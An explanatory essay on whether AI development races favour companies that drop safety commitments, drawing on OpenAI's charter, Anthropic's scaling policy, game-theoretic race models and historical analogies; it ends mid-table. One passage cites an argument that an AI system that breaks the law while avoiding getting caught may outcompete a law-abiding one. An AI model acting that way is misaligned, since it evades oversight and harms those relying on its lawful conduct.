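# Do AI development races reward those least bound by their promises?

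## What an AI race is and what it means to be bound by a promise

In 2018 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, published a charter describing how it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the charter is general, but one clause is a specific promise. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

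OpenAI could lose most of what it competes for by keeping this promise. If its leaders decided that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, met the conditions, OpenAI would presumably have to stop training and selling competing models and lend Anthropic its engineers and computing power. Investors who had paid for a share in the winner would instead own part of a company helping a rival win. OpenAI could not easily change its mind later, since a developer that stops for half a year falls far behind. The clause also applies only when somebody is close to AGI, which is when OpenAI would lose the most by giving up.

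OpenAI also left itself a good deal of discretion. The charter names nobody outside the company to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it has come, and it also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which omits the clause. Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands.

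By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The following week Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. This cooperation fell well short of what the clause describes. The three companies kept competing, and OpenAI released a new flagship model in November.

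Companies and governments have made many other promises about how they will develop AI, and keeping most of them puts a developer at some disadvantage if its rivals carry on. Some people conclude that those most willing to drop inconvenient promises will tend to win. Others think that developers who are trusted attract the staff, money and government support that decide who wins. Competition may also weaken everyone's promises without favouring anyone in particular.

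### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

An AI race is a competition in which being first to a more capable AI system brings a large advantage. Part of the advantage is commercial, but some people expect far more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why. AI systems already help to build their successors. If that help becomes large enough, each generation could speed up the next in an "intelligence explosion", and a state or company that got there first might gain a lead nobody could close. The paper argues against racing, and it also reports doubts about this picture: new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and spies might soon wipe out a lead. But even if the theory is wrong, each side's fear that the other might get there first is enough to cause a race.

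That fear is common in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China won't, Axios reported. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the race between the United States and China may be more one-sided than the race between companies.

Among the companies, three American frontier developers (companies building AI systems at or near the highest level of capability) are close together at the front. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its index of model capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later Google had a model that scored 60. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI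 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a different leader, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. It is therefore safer to say that Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead than to name one winner. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are behind the front group, and The Information called them "lagging competitors" in the summer of 2026.

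The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Estimates of their distance from the front vary with the model and the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model of this type, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
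- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four months to 14.

Three months is thus at the short end, and it may understate how far Moonshot trails in some fields. In July 2026, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found its previous model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

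All these figures compare public models, and the companies have stronger ones in-house. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems, Axios reported. The true order could differ from the published one. Leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. When leads are that short, even a promise that delays a company by a few weeks might change who is in front.

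### Five kinds of commitment

A prior commitment is an earlier public promise, charter clause, legal structure or policy that limits what an actor may do now. AI developers have made five main kinds.

- Safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. Under the version of October 2024, Anthropic (2026) had to strengthen its security and its protections against misuse once a model reached certain levels of capability.
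- Limits on use rule out particular customers or purposes. Anthropic refused to let its models run autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department then stopped using them, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.
- Ownership and governance structures decide who can overrule whom inside a company. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the shareholders, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports.
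- Promises to share benefits concern what happens to the gains. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* the company pointed to a cap on its shareholders' returns, which it has since removed, as a way of sharing them.
- Pledges to governments are usually voluntary. In July 2023 seven American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before release.

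The categories overlap. OpenAI presented its profit cap both as a way to share wealth and as a check on its own incentives, and its statement of purpose has changed along with its ownership. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. OpenAI's 2018 clause about assisting a rival doesn't fit neatly into any of the five categories. It is perhaps closest to a safety framework, since a stated level of progress by the rival, rather than by OpenAI, triggers a stated action.

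### Few promises, broken promises and untested ones

The least bound competitor is one that has made few commitments, or is ready to drop them when they put it at a disadvantage. People often confuse these two conditions with each other and with a third, in which a company has made a promise that never stopped it from doing what it wanted.

A company that has never said it would pause for safety reasons breaks no promise by carrying on. Its critics may think it reckless, but they can't tell from this whether it keeps its word. A customer or a government might find it quite reliable within the narrow range of things it has agreed to.

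They learn more when a company breaks a promise, though some breaches are much more serious than others. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed several shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic was judging its own lapse and setting its own new deadline. Rewriting a rule openly is more honest than ignoring it, but a company that can rewrite its rules whenever they become inconvenient is not tightly bound by them.

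Untested promises are easy to misread. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions of its 2018 clause, so eight years without a breach are little evidence of what it would do if one did. The same problem arises whenever a company decides for itself whether the conditions of its promise have been met. Anthropic's framework required it to make a formal case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a certain threshold in automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it published a risk report anyway. The company admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and rested on more subjective judgment than it would like.

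These differences affect how to read the current standings. Anthropic has published safety commitments since 2023 and now has the top model on one prominent index. This is good evidence that promises don't hold a company back only if the promises constrained Anthropic at some point and Anthropic kept them. Someone who thinks races reward the least bound can reply that in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its commitment to delay dangerous models.

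### Selection and adaptation

Races might weaken promises in two ways. The first is selection, a change in who leads because actors of one kind win and others fall behind. Imagine two companies, North and South, which each need twelve months to build their next system. North has promised two months of safety testing before any release, and South has promised nothing. If North keeps its word, South releases in month 12 and North in month 14. In those two months, South signs up the biggest customers and raises money for the next round. South takes the lead because it made no promise, though neither company has changed its behavior.

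Now suppose that North's managers foresee this and cancel the tests. Both companies release in month 12 and neither gains on the other, but North's conduct has changed. This is adaptation, a change in how the same actors behave under competitive pressure.

The two can look much the same from outside, because either way the first new system on the market has skipped the testing. To tell them apart, an observer has to check separately whether the leading companies are the ones that promised least and whether individual companies loosen their promises as rivals catch up. Both can happen at once. Selection also need not favour South. If North's promise attracts engineers whose work saves three months, North releases in month 11 with its testing done.

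People in the field describe both selection and adaptation. Anthropic described selection when it warned, in a remark quoted by Lawfare, that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". Bessent's claim about China applies the same logic to states. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes adaptation. He told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's warning may be true, but it deserves some caution because a company that would rather not pause has an obvious use for the argument that pausing alone is pointless.

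### Why it matters who wins

Some of the most important promises apply only after the race. OpenAI promised in its charter to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". In 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He also reserved the right to change OpenAI's principles, as long as it was open about the changes. If breaking promises helps a company win, assurances like these are weak evidence of what the winner will do.

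Suppose that every company in a race promises to share the gains, and that half would keep this costly promise while half would break it. If both kinds of company are equally likely to win, the chance that the winner would keep its promise is one in two. If a company that would break the promise is three times as likely to win as one that would keep it, that chance falls to one in four. The promise doesn't help anyone tell the two kinds apart, because every company made it. These numbers are invented, and people disagree about the size of the real effect, if there is one.

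Adaptation would give more reason for hope. If North dropped its tests only because South was about to overtake it, the pressure to break its promise would end with the race, and North might then share its gains as it said it would. Its past breaches would be better evidence about the competition than about the company. But a winner with no serious rivals would also face few people who could punish it for breaking its word. Customers would have nowhere better to go, and a government might depend on the winner's systems. Whether the winner kept a promise to share power would then depend largely on the intentions of whoever held that power.

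## The case that those least bound by promises win

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keeping a promise about safety, permitted uses or shared benefits costs a developer time or money.
2. Small leads decide the race.
3. Dropping a promise is cheap.
4. So the winners will disproportionately be developers that drop their promises.

Almost by definition, a promise that changes what a company does costs it something. A company can put the same engineers and chips to work on safety or on making its models more capable. As *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, a company that chooses freely will stop spending on safety once the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A promise that makes any difference pushes the company past that point.

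An early lead might also last, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several reasons why. Besides AI's role in building its successors, it cites users' prompts and corrections, which help a company improve its model, and the cost of switching for customers who have built their work around one system. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump making the point more simply: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

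Safety frameworks were never very strict, so a company can drop a promise without much penalty. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards. This did not depend on "commitments being ironclad", only on companies finding it embarrassing to fall short. Embarrassment is a weak deterrent if the winner gets control of the most important technology in history.

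The conclusion also requires that developers differ in how ready they are to break their promises. Without such differences, the argument predicts that developers will adapt to competitive pressure, but not that the race will favor those least bound by their promises.

### Who makes the argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives one of the bluntest versions of this case. It accepts that many employees of AI companies care about safety, but argues that their values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", because a company that doesn't hurry will perish. It argues similarly that an AI system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the law-abiding system may lose out where detection is unlikely or fines are low.

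A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, describes how this might happen to companies. Cautious labs adopt demanding new safeguards that reckless labs skip. Investors then favour whoever is ahead, and AI that helps to improve itself widens the gap, until the cautious labs are "virtually obsolete". But the post predicts this only if the new safeguards are a heavy burden. If cautious labs do only moderately more checking than their rivals, a lucky breakthrough could make up the difference.

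Anthropic used a version of the argument when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but changed its commitments out of concern that it might. The company separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from the more ambitious steps it recommends to the whole industry.

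Other people who seem to hold this view are describing how companies adapt to competition. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2026 that AI companies which don't do the same as their rivals are "going to disappear", according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon was worried about the future, and also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

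Governments can reason the same way. The Trump administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, which assumes that rules cause delays and that delays matter. Rendall and colleagues think this attitude risks a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China.

### When skill decides the race

It might seem easy to confirm the argument with a mathematical model. But an early model of AI races, on which several later ones build, gives a different answer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

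- Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's precautions matter.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

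Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point seldom outweighs the differences in skill. If μ is below 1, a team that takes no precautions can beat any careful rival. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is se higher if it wins than if a rival does, so it gains εse/μ. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s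 = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster.

If each team knows only its own skill, more skilled teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway and so have less to gain from cutting corners. A team with skill x chooses a level of care s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

When every team's skill is public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s, so the probability that its AI works would be less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gains from overtaking only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and wins. At maximum enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 therefore accepts a 90% risk of disaster.

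The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. The race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a result that surprised the authors.

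In all three cases the most skilled team wins. When each team knows only its own skill, caution rises with skill, so no rival is more careful than the winner. The race does not select the reckless, but there is plenty of adaptation, because it makes the winner less safe than it would be without rivals.

Real races may be less predictable than this model, in which the slightest advantage guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, treats that certainty as an extreme case and adds an element of luck. Less skilled teams cut more corners in its model too, and luck sometimes lets one of them win. Luck also gives most teams less reason to cut corners, since doing so is less likely to pay off. Races are therefore usually more dangerous when small leads decide the outcome.

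This complicates the argument that the least bound win. Teams have the strongest reason to lower their standards when small leads decide the race, but the most able team still comes first in that case. Careless teams that are behind do better when small leads matter less. The second premise therefore supports adaptation more clearly than selection, at least where teams are reckless because they are behind.

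### When speed decides the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between teams that differ in conduct but not in skill. Two teams compete for a prize, B, that takes W rounds of safe work to reach. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1. Each round also brings in some income from products developed along the way, and a faster team gets a larger share.

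A team that always cuts corners on safety has a probability r of a setback that wipes out all its gains, and a team that cuts corners half the time runs half that risk. Either may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more, and calculate which of three strategies becomes common. The strategies are always playing safe, never playing safe, and starting safely and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round.

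In a short race, the prize dwarfs the income. In one of their examples the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds, so it comes to 100 a round, against an income of 4 for the two teams to share. The income can then be ignored, and the results follow from a few lines of algebra:

- Two safe teams share the prize and earn B/2W a round each.
- Two unsafe teams also share it, but they finish sooner and may suffer a setback. They earn (1 − r)sB/2W each.
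- When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team earns (1 − r)sB/W and the safe team gets no part of the prize.

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s = 1.5. But safe conduct spreads only if it earns more than unsafe conduct on average across safe and unsafe opponents, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams would be better off if they all played safe, but unsafe conduct takes over. According to the abstract, in short races "those who completely ignore the safety precautions are bound to win the race".

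This is much closer to the argument about promises, but it depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the fastest team takes the whole prize, however small its advantage. An unsafe team that is only 1% faster still drives out safe conduct unless its risk of a setback is above 67%. Another is that safe teams get nothing when an unsafe rival fails. If a safe team collected the prize instead, and nothing else changed, the 78% threshold would fall to about 54%. That alternative seems more realistic for many setbacks, because if an accident forced one AI company to withdraw its products, its customers would probably turn to another.

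The chance of being found out makes little difference in a short race, because a team that gets caught loses only its income and can still win the prize. This holds even if it loses its income in all later rounds too. In a long race the prize is too far off to matter much, and Han and colleagues find that safe conduct generally prevails. Income matters most there, so the chance of getting caught does a lot to deter unsafe conduct. Whether exposure deters a company in practice may therefore depend on whether it loses only some sales or also its chance of winning.

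A race with more teams is more likely to include one that ignores precautions, and one such team is enough to beat everyone else. If each team had a 20% chance of ignoring precautions, at least one would do so in 36% of races between two teams and 67% of races among five.

These results reflect both selection and adaptation. Selection occurs within each race, because an unsafe team beats a safe one unless the unsafe team suffers a setback. Unsafe conduct also spreads across the population as other teams imitate it, which is adaptation. Many of the unsafe teams that Han and colleagues report as dominant may therefore be former promise-keepers.

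Teams can also differ in how many rivals they face. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which a few teams compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct then becomes considerably rarer in both short and long races. Placing the teams on a regular grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, changes almost nothing. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry through a minority of well-connected companies. But they simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 teams, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI.

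### A race of 30 steps

A simpler example shows how much the outcome depends on the risks a promise-breaker runs. Suppose a race is 30 steps long. A developer that keeps its promises advances 1 step a round and finishes in 30 rounds. One that breaks them advances 1.5 steps a round and finishes in 20, so it always wins if nothing goes wrong.

Now suppose that in every round the breaker has a probability p of a setback that puts it out of the race, such as an accident, a government ban or a scandal that drives away its customers. The breaker wins only if it gets through all 20 rounds, which has a probability of (1 − p)^20. It wins 82% of the time if p is 1% and 36% of the time if p is 5%. The two developers are equally likely to win when p is about 3.4%.

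The next table shows how often the breaker wins for different race lengths and breaker speeds, with p held at 2%.

| Length of race | 1.2 steps a round | 1.5 steps a round | 2 steps a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| 30 steps | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| 60 steps | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| 120 steps | 13% | 20% | 30% |

Doubling the length of the race roughly halves the risk per round that the breaker can take and still have an even chance of winning. For a breaker that moves 1.5 steps a round, that risk is 3.4% in a race of 30 steps, 1.7% in one of 60 and 0.9% in one of 120. So someone who expects the AI race to end within a year or two should worry more about promise-breakers than someone who expects it to last for decades.

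When a setback ends the race, extra speed helps the breaker only by leaving fewer rounds in which something can go wrong, because finishing one round ahead is as good as finishing ten ahead. Speed matters more if setbacks only delay the breaker. At 1.5 steps a round, it can lose nine rounds and still finish first, compared with only four at 1.2 steps. A breaker with a large speed advantage can therefore survive several fines, recalls or investigations, as long as none stops it for good.

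An escape clause doesn't help the keeper much. Suppose the keeper stops keeping its promise as soon as it sees the breaker's first move. It takes 1 step in the first round and 1.5 in each later round. After 20 rounds it has covered 29.5 steps, and the breaker has just finished. The keeper has given up its safeguards and still loses, unless the breaker suffers a setback. In a more realistic model, skill and luck would easily outweigh half a step, and a company with an escape clause might well catch up. But using the clause wouldn't recover the time the company lost before it noticed what its rival was doing.

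### Whether the models show that the unscrupulous win

Many models of AI races can show how far standards fall, but not whether people with fewer scruples win. The players in these models all want the same things and respond to pressure in the same way, so any of them would cut the same corners in the same position.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical competitors that both deploy AGI too early, even when they expect to be worse off for it. A catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, so the fear of one doesn't make either of them wait. Neither is less scrupulous than the other, and either could win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the players differ only in capability. If both countries pause, a frontrunner whose lead is as large as the uncertainty about progress wins 73% of the time, because it started further ahead.

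| Model | How the players differ | Who tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Skill | The most skilled |
| Emery and colleagues | Skill | Usually the more skilled, sometimes a lucky laggard |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Capability | Usually the more capable |
| Tan | Not at all | Either |
| Han and colleagues | Whether they take precautions | In short races, the unsafe, unless a setback stops them |
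| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Whether they take precautions, and number of rivals | Safe teams more often than in an equal field |

Han and colleagues come closest to testing the argument, since their model includes teams that always take precautions and teams that never do. But they get their result by assuming the argument's own premises, that unsafe teams are faster and that the fastest team takes everything. The model can show how large the risk of failure would have to be to change the result, but it isn't evidence that the premises are true of AI companies.

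Suppose that one of two teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues always takes full precautions and the other takes none, however skilled they are. The careful team wins only if its skill exceeds its rival's by more than 1, which has a probability of (μ − 1)²/(2μ²) when μ is at least 1. The reckless team therefore always wins if μ is 1. It wins 88% of the time if μ is 2, 68% if μ is 5, and about 60% if μ is 10.

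So if teams differ in their scruples, the race favors the less scrupulous, but the effect may be weak. The reckless team wins three times as often as the careful one when differences in skill are 3.4 times what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, and its advantage shrinks as those differences grow. In the real race, "skill" would have to include money, chips, data and talent, and companies differ greatly in all of these. A promise that delays a company by a week is unlikely to decide such a race, but a promise to stop for half a year could easily do so.

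The calculation also assumes that careful and reckless teams are equally skilled on average. That would be wrong if a company's promises attracted the best engineers, or put them off.

Besides the mathematical models, there is a little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that winners of a simulated race had chosen the unsafe option somewhat more often than losers, although participants' general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

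### Objections to the premises

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety's effect on the race is "too small to matter". He estimates that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If a 2% higher cost meant a 2% delay, a twelve-month project would finish about a week late. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that companies can't keep safety work separate from their other work, and that the extra coordination slows down each round of improvements. Even if Alexander is right, his figures cover only testing and similar requirements, not a promise to pause or to turn away a large customer, which could set a company back much further.

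It is also doubtful that being first brings a lasting advantage. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't especially advantage America, and that all developed countries have it today. His argument is about AI as a normal technology, however important, and would not apply if the first company to automate AI research could keep widening its lead. Choi and colleagues add that a company may do better by letting a rival go first. If its own tests are imprecise, it can learn from the rival's release whether the technology is safe, without bearing the losses from an accident if it isn't.

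Dropping a promise may also be risky. Companies can rewrite their own policies, but some of those policies have become the basis for laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. These frameworks helped to shape California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that drops a promise which is now a legal duty risks legal penalties as well as embarrassment. The law also applies to competitors that do business in the same place, so keeping the promise no longer puts the company at much of a disadvantage.

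## The case that being trusted wins

To build a frontier model, a company needs researchers who could work elsewhere, investors with other uses for their money, and chips that many buyers want. It also needs customers to hand over private data and governments to permit its data centres. Most of these people commit before they know how the company will behave, so they have to rely partly on trust. Those who think trustworthiness wins races argue that these people will favour a developer that keeps its word, or ask for less in return. A developer that breaks its promises might save a few weeks but lose much more when engineers leave or investors demand better terms.

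Even on this argument, keeping promises takes time. If North spends two months on testing, it has to do twelve months of building in ten to release at the same time as South, which means working 20% faster. If it had promised a six-month pause instead, it would have to work twice as fast. The better staff and cheaper capital that trust brings might well make a company 20% faster, but they are unlikely to double its speed. Trust is therefore more likely to make up for the delay from modest promises than from the ones that would slow a company most.

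### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of this view, and his company has an obvious interest in it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic set out to show a careful developer can succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

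The race-to-the-top argument is mainly that Anthropic changes its rivals, not that it beats them. If a practice attracts good engineers and every rival then adopts it, engineers who care about it no longer have that reason to prefer Anthropic. The company that starts the race therefore benefits less as more rivals copy it. Copying also removes the disadvantage of following the practice, since no company falls behind if all are slowed equally. Anthropic would keep an advantage only if it kept finding new practices, or if nobody believed its rivals when they announced that they had adopted the existing ones.

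Amodei's evidence is also weak. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, or say how many recruits gave such reasons. New recruits may tell their boss what he wants to hear, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. *Two Anthropics*, an essay last updated in August 2026, points out that similar safety frameworks at other companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because regulators were pressing all the companies at once. But some of those regulators borrowed from the companies' frameworks, so Anthropic may have influenced its rivals through regulation. Figures on who joins and leaves each company would be better evidence than either side's impressions.

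Amodei also doesn't claim that caution always helps a company commercially. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He now wants the whole industry to slow down, and has called for legislation and coordination between companies. In September he wrote that coordination is appealing partly because developers would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he expected a company that slowed down alone to win, he would have less need for his rivals to join in.

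### Why anyone would want to be bound

Giving up options can make someone stronger. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a company's legal right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because its lenders could do nothing if it failed to pay. Being able to make promises that others will rely on is valuable, and it depends on being unable to escape those promises easily.

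Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy may decide not to fight. An AI company might bind itself to race whatever happens, hoping its rivals will give up. *The Commitment Races problem* warns that agents who reason like this may rush to commit first, sometimes with disastrous results. The ability to make binding commitments therefore helps reckless developers as well as careful ones.

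Schelling's borrower needs a court to bind him, but a conscience can also bind people. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asks whether a purely selfish person would want one. A conscience stops people from cheating even when cheating would benefit them, but some opportunities are open only to people whom others trust. Frank argues that someone who blushes when lying can gain a good deal if other people know it.

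To illustrate his reasoning, suppose that people pair up to do business. Two honest partners earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. If an honest person works with a cheat, the cheat earns 6 and the honest person earns nothing. Whichever type earns more becomes more common. Let h be the share of people who are honest.

- If nobody can tell the types apart, people pair up at random. An honest person earns 4h on average, and a cheat earns 6h + 2(1 − h), which is 4h + 2. Cheats always earn 2 more, so honesty dies out.
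- If anybody can tell at a glance, honest people work only with each other and earn 4. The cheats have to work with each other and earn 2, so cheating dies out.
- If it costs 1 to find out what a partner is like, an honest person who checks earns 3, and one who takes a chance earns 4h. Checking is worthwhile only while h is below 75%. Below that level honest people check, earn more than the cheats and become more common. Above it they stop checking and the cheats do better. The population settles at about 75% honest.

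If checking costs k, the share of honest people settles at 1 − k/4, as long as k is less than 2. That share is 88% at k = 0.5 and 63% at k = 1.5. If k is more than 2, honest people who check earn less than cheats, and honesty disappears. A small rise in the cost of checking, from just below 2 to just above it, can therefore cut the honest share from about 50% to zero.

In the example, honest people and cheats end up doing equally well when checking takes effort or money, so honesty survives without winning. Cheats do best when most people are honest, because nobody bothers to check. An AI race differs in having only a handful of competitors and perhaps one big prize, but engineers and investors face the same problem of telling honest companies from cheats. Learning how carefully a company trains its models takes a lot of effort or money, and a company shows no outward sign of dishonesty,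 as a person might by blushing. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would make checking easier.

### How England's rulers became able to borrow

Governments that borrow money face the same problem, and historians can measure how well they solved it. The political scientist Gary Cox, in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, recalls Machiavelli's advice that a wise ruler should not keep his word when it would put him at a disadvantage. England's early Stuart kings often acted this way. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe a one-year loan of about £100,000 that James I raised in 1617 at 10% interest. James paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8% and repaid the money only in 1628. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow from London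 or abroad.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament removed James II and imposed conditions on his successors. North and Weingast argue that these conditions made the Crown's promises believable. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him, or change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where wealthy people had a say. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest, so a default on old loans would have made it hard for the government to use new ones.

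North and Weingast's figures show how much more the government could borrow, and at what price:

| | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
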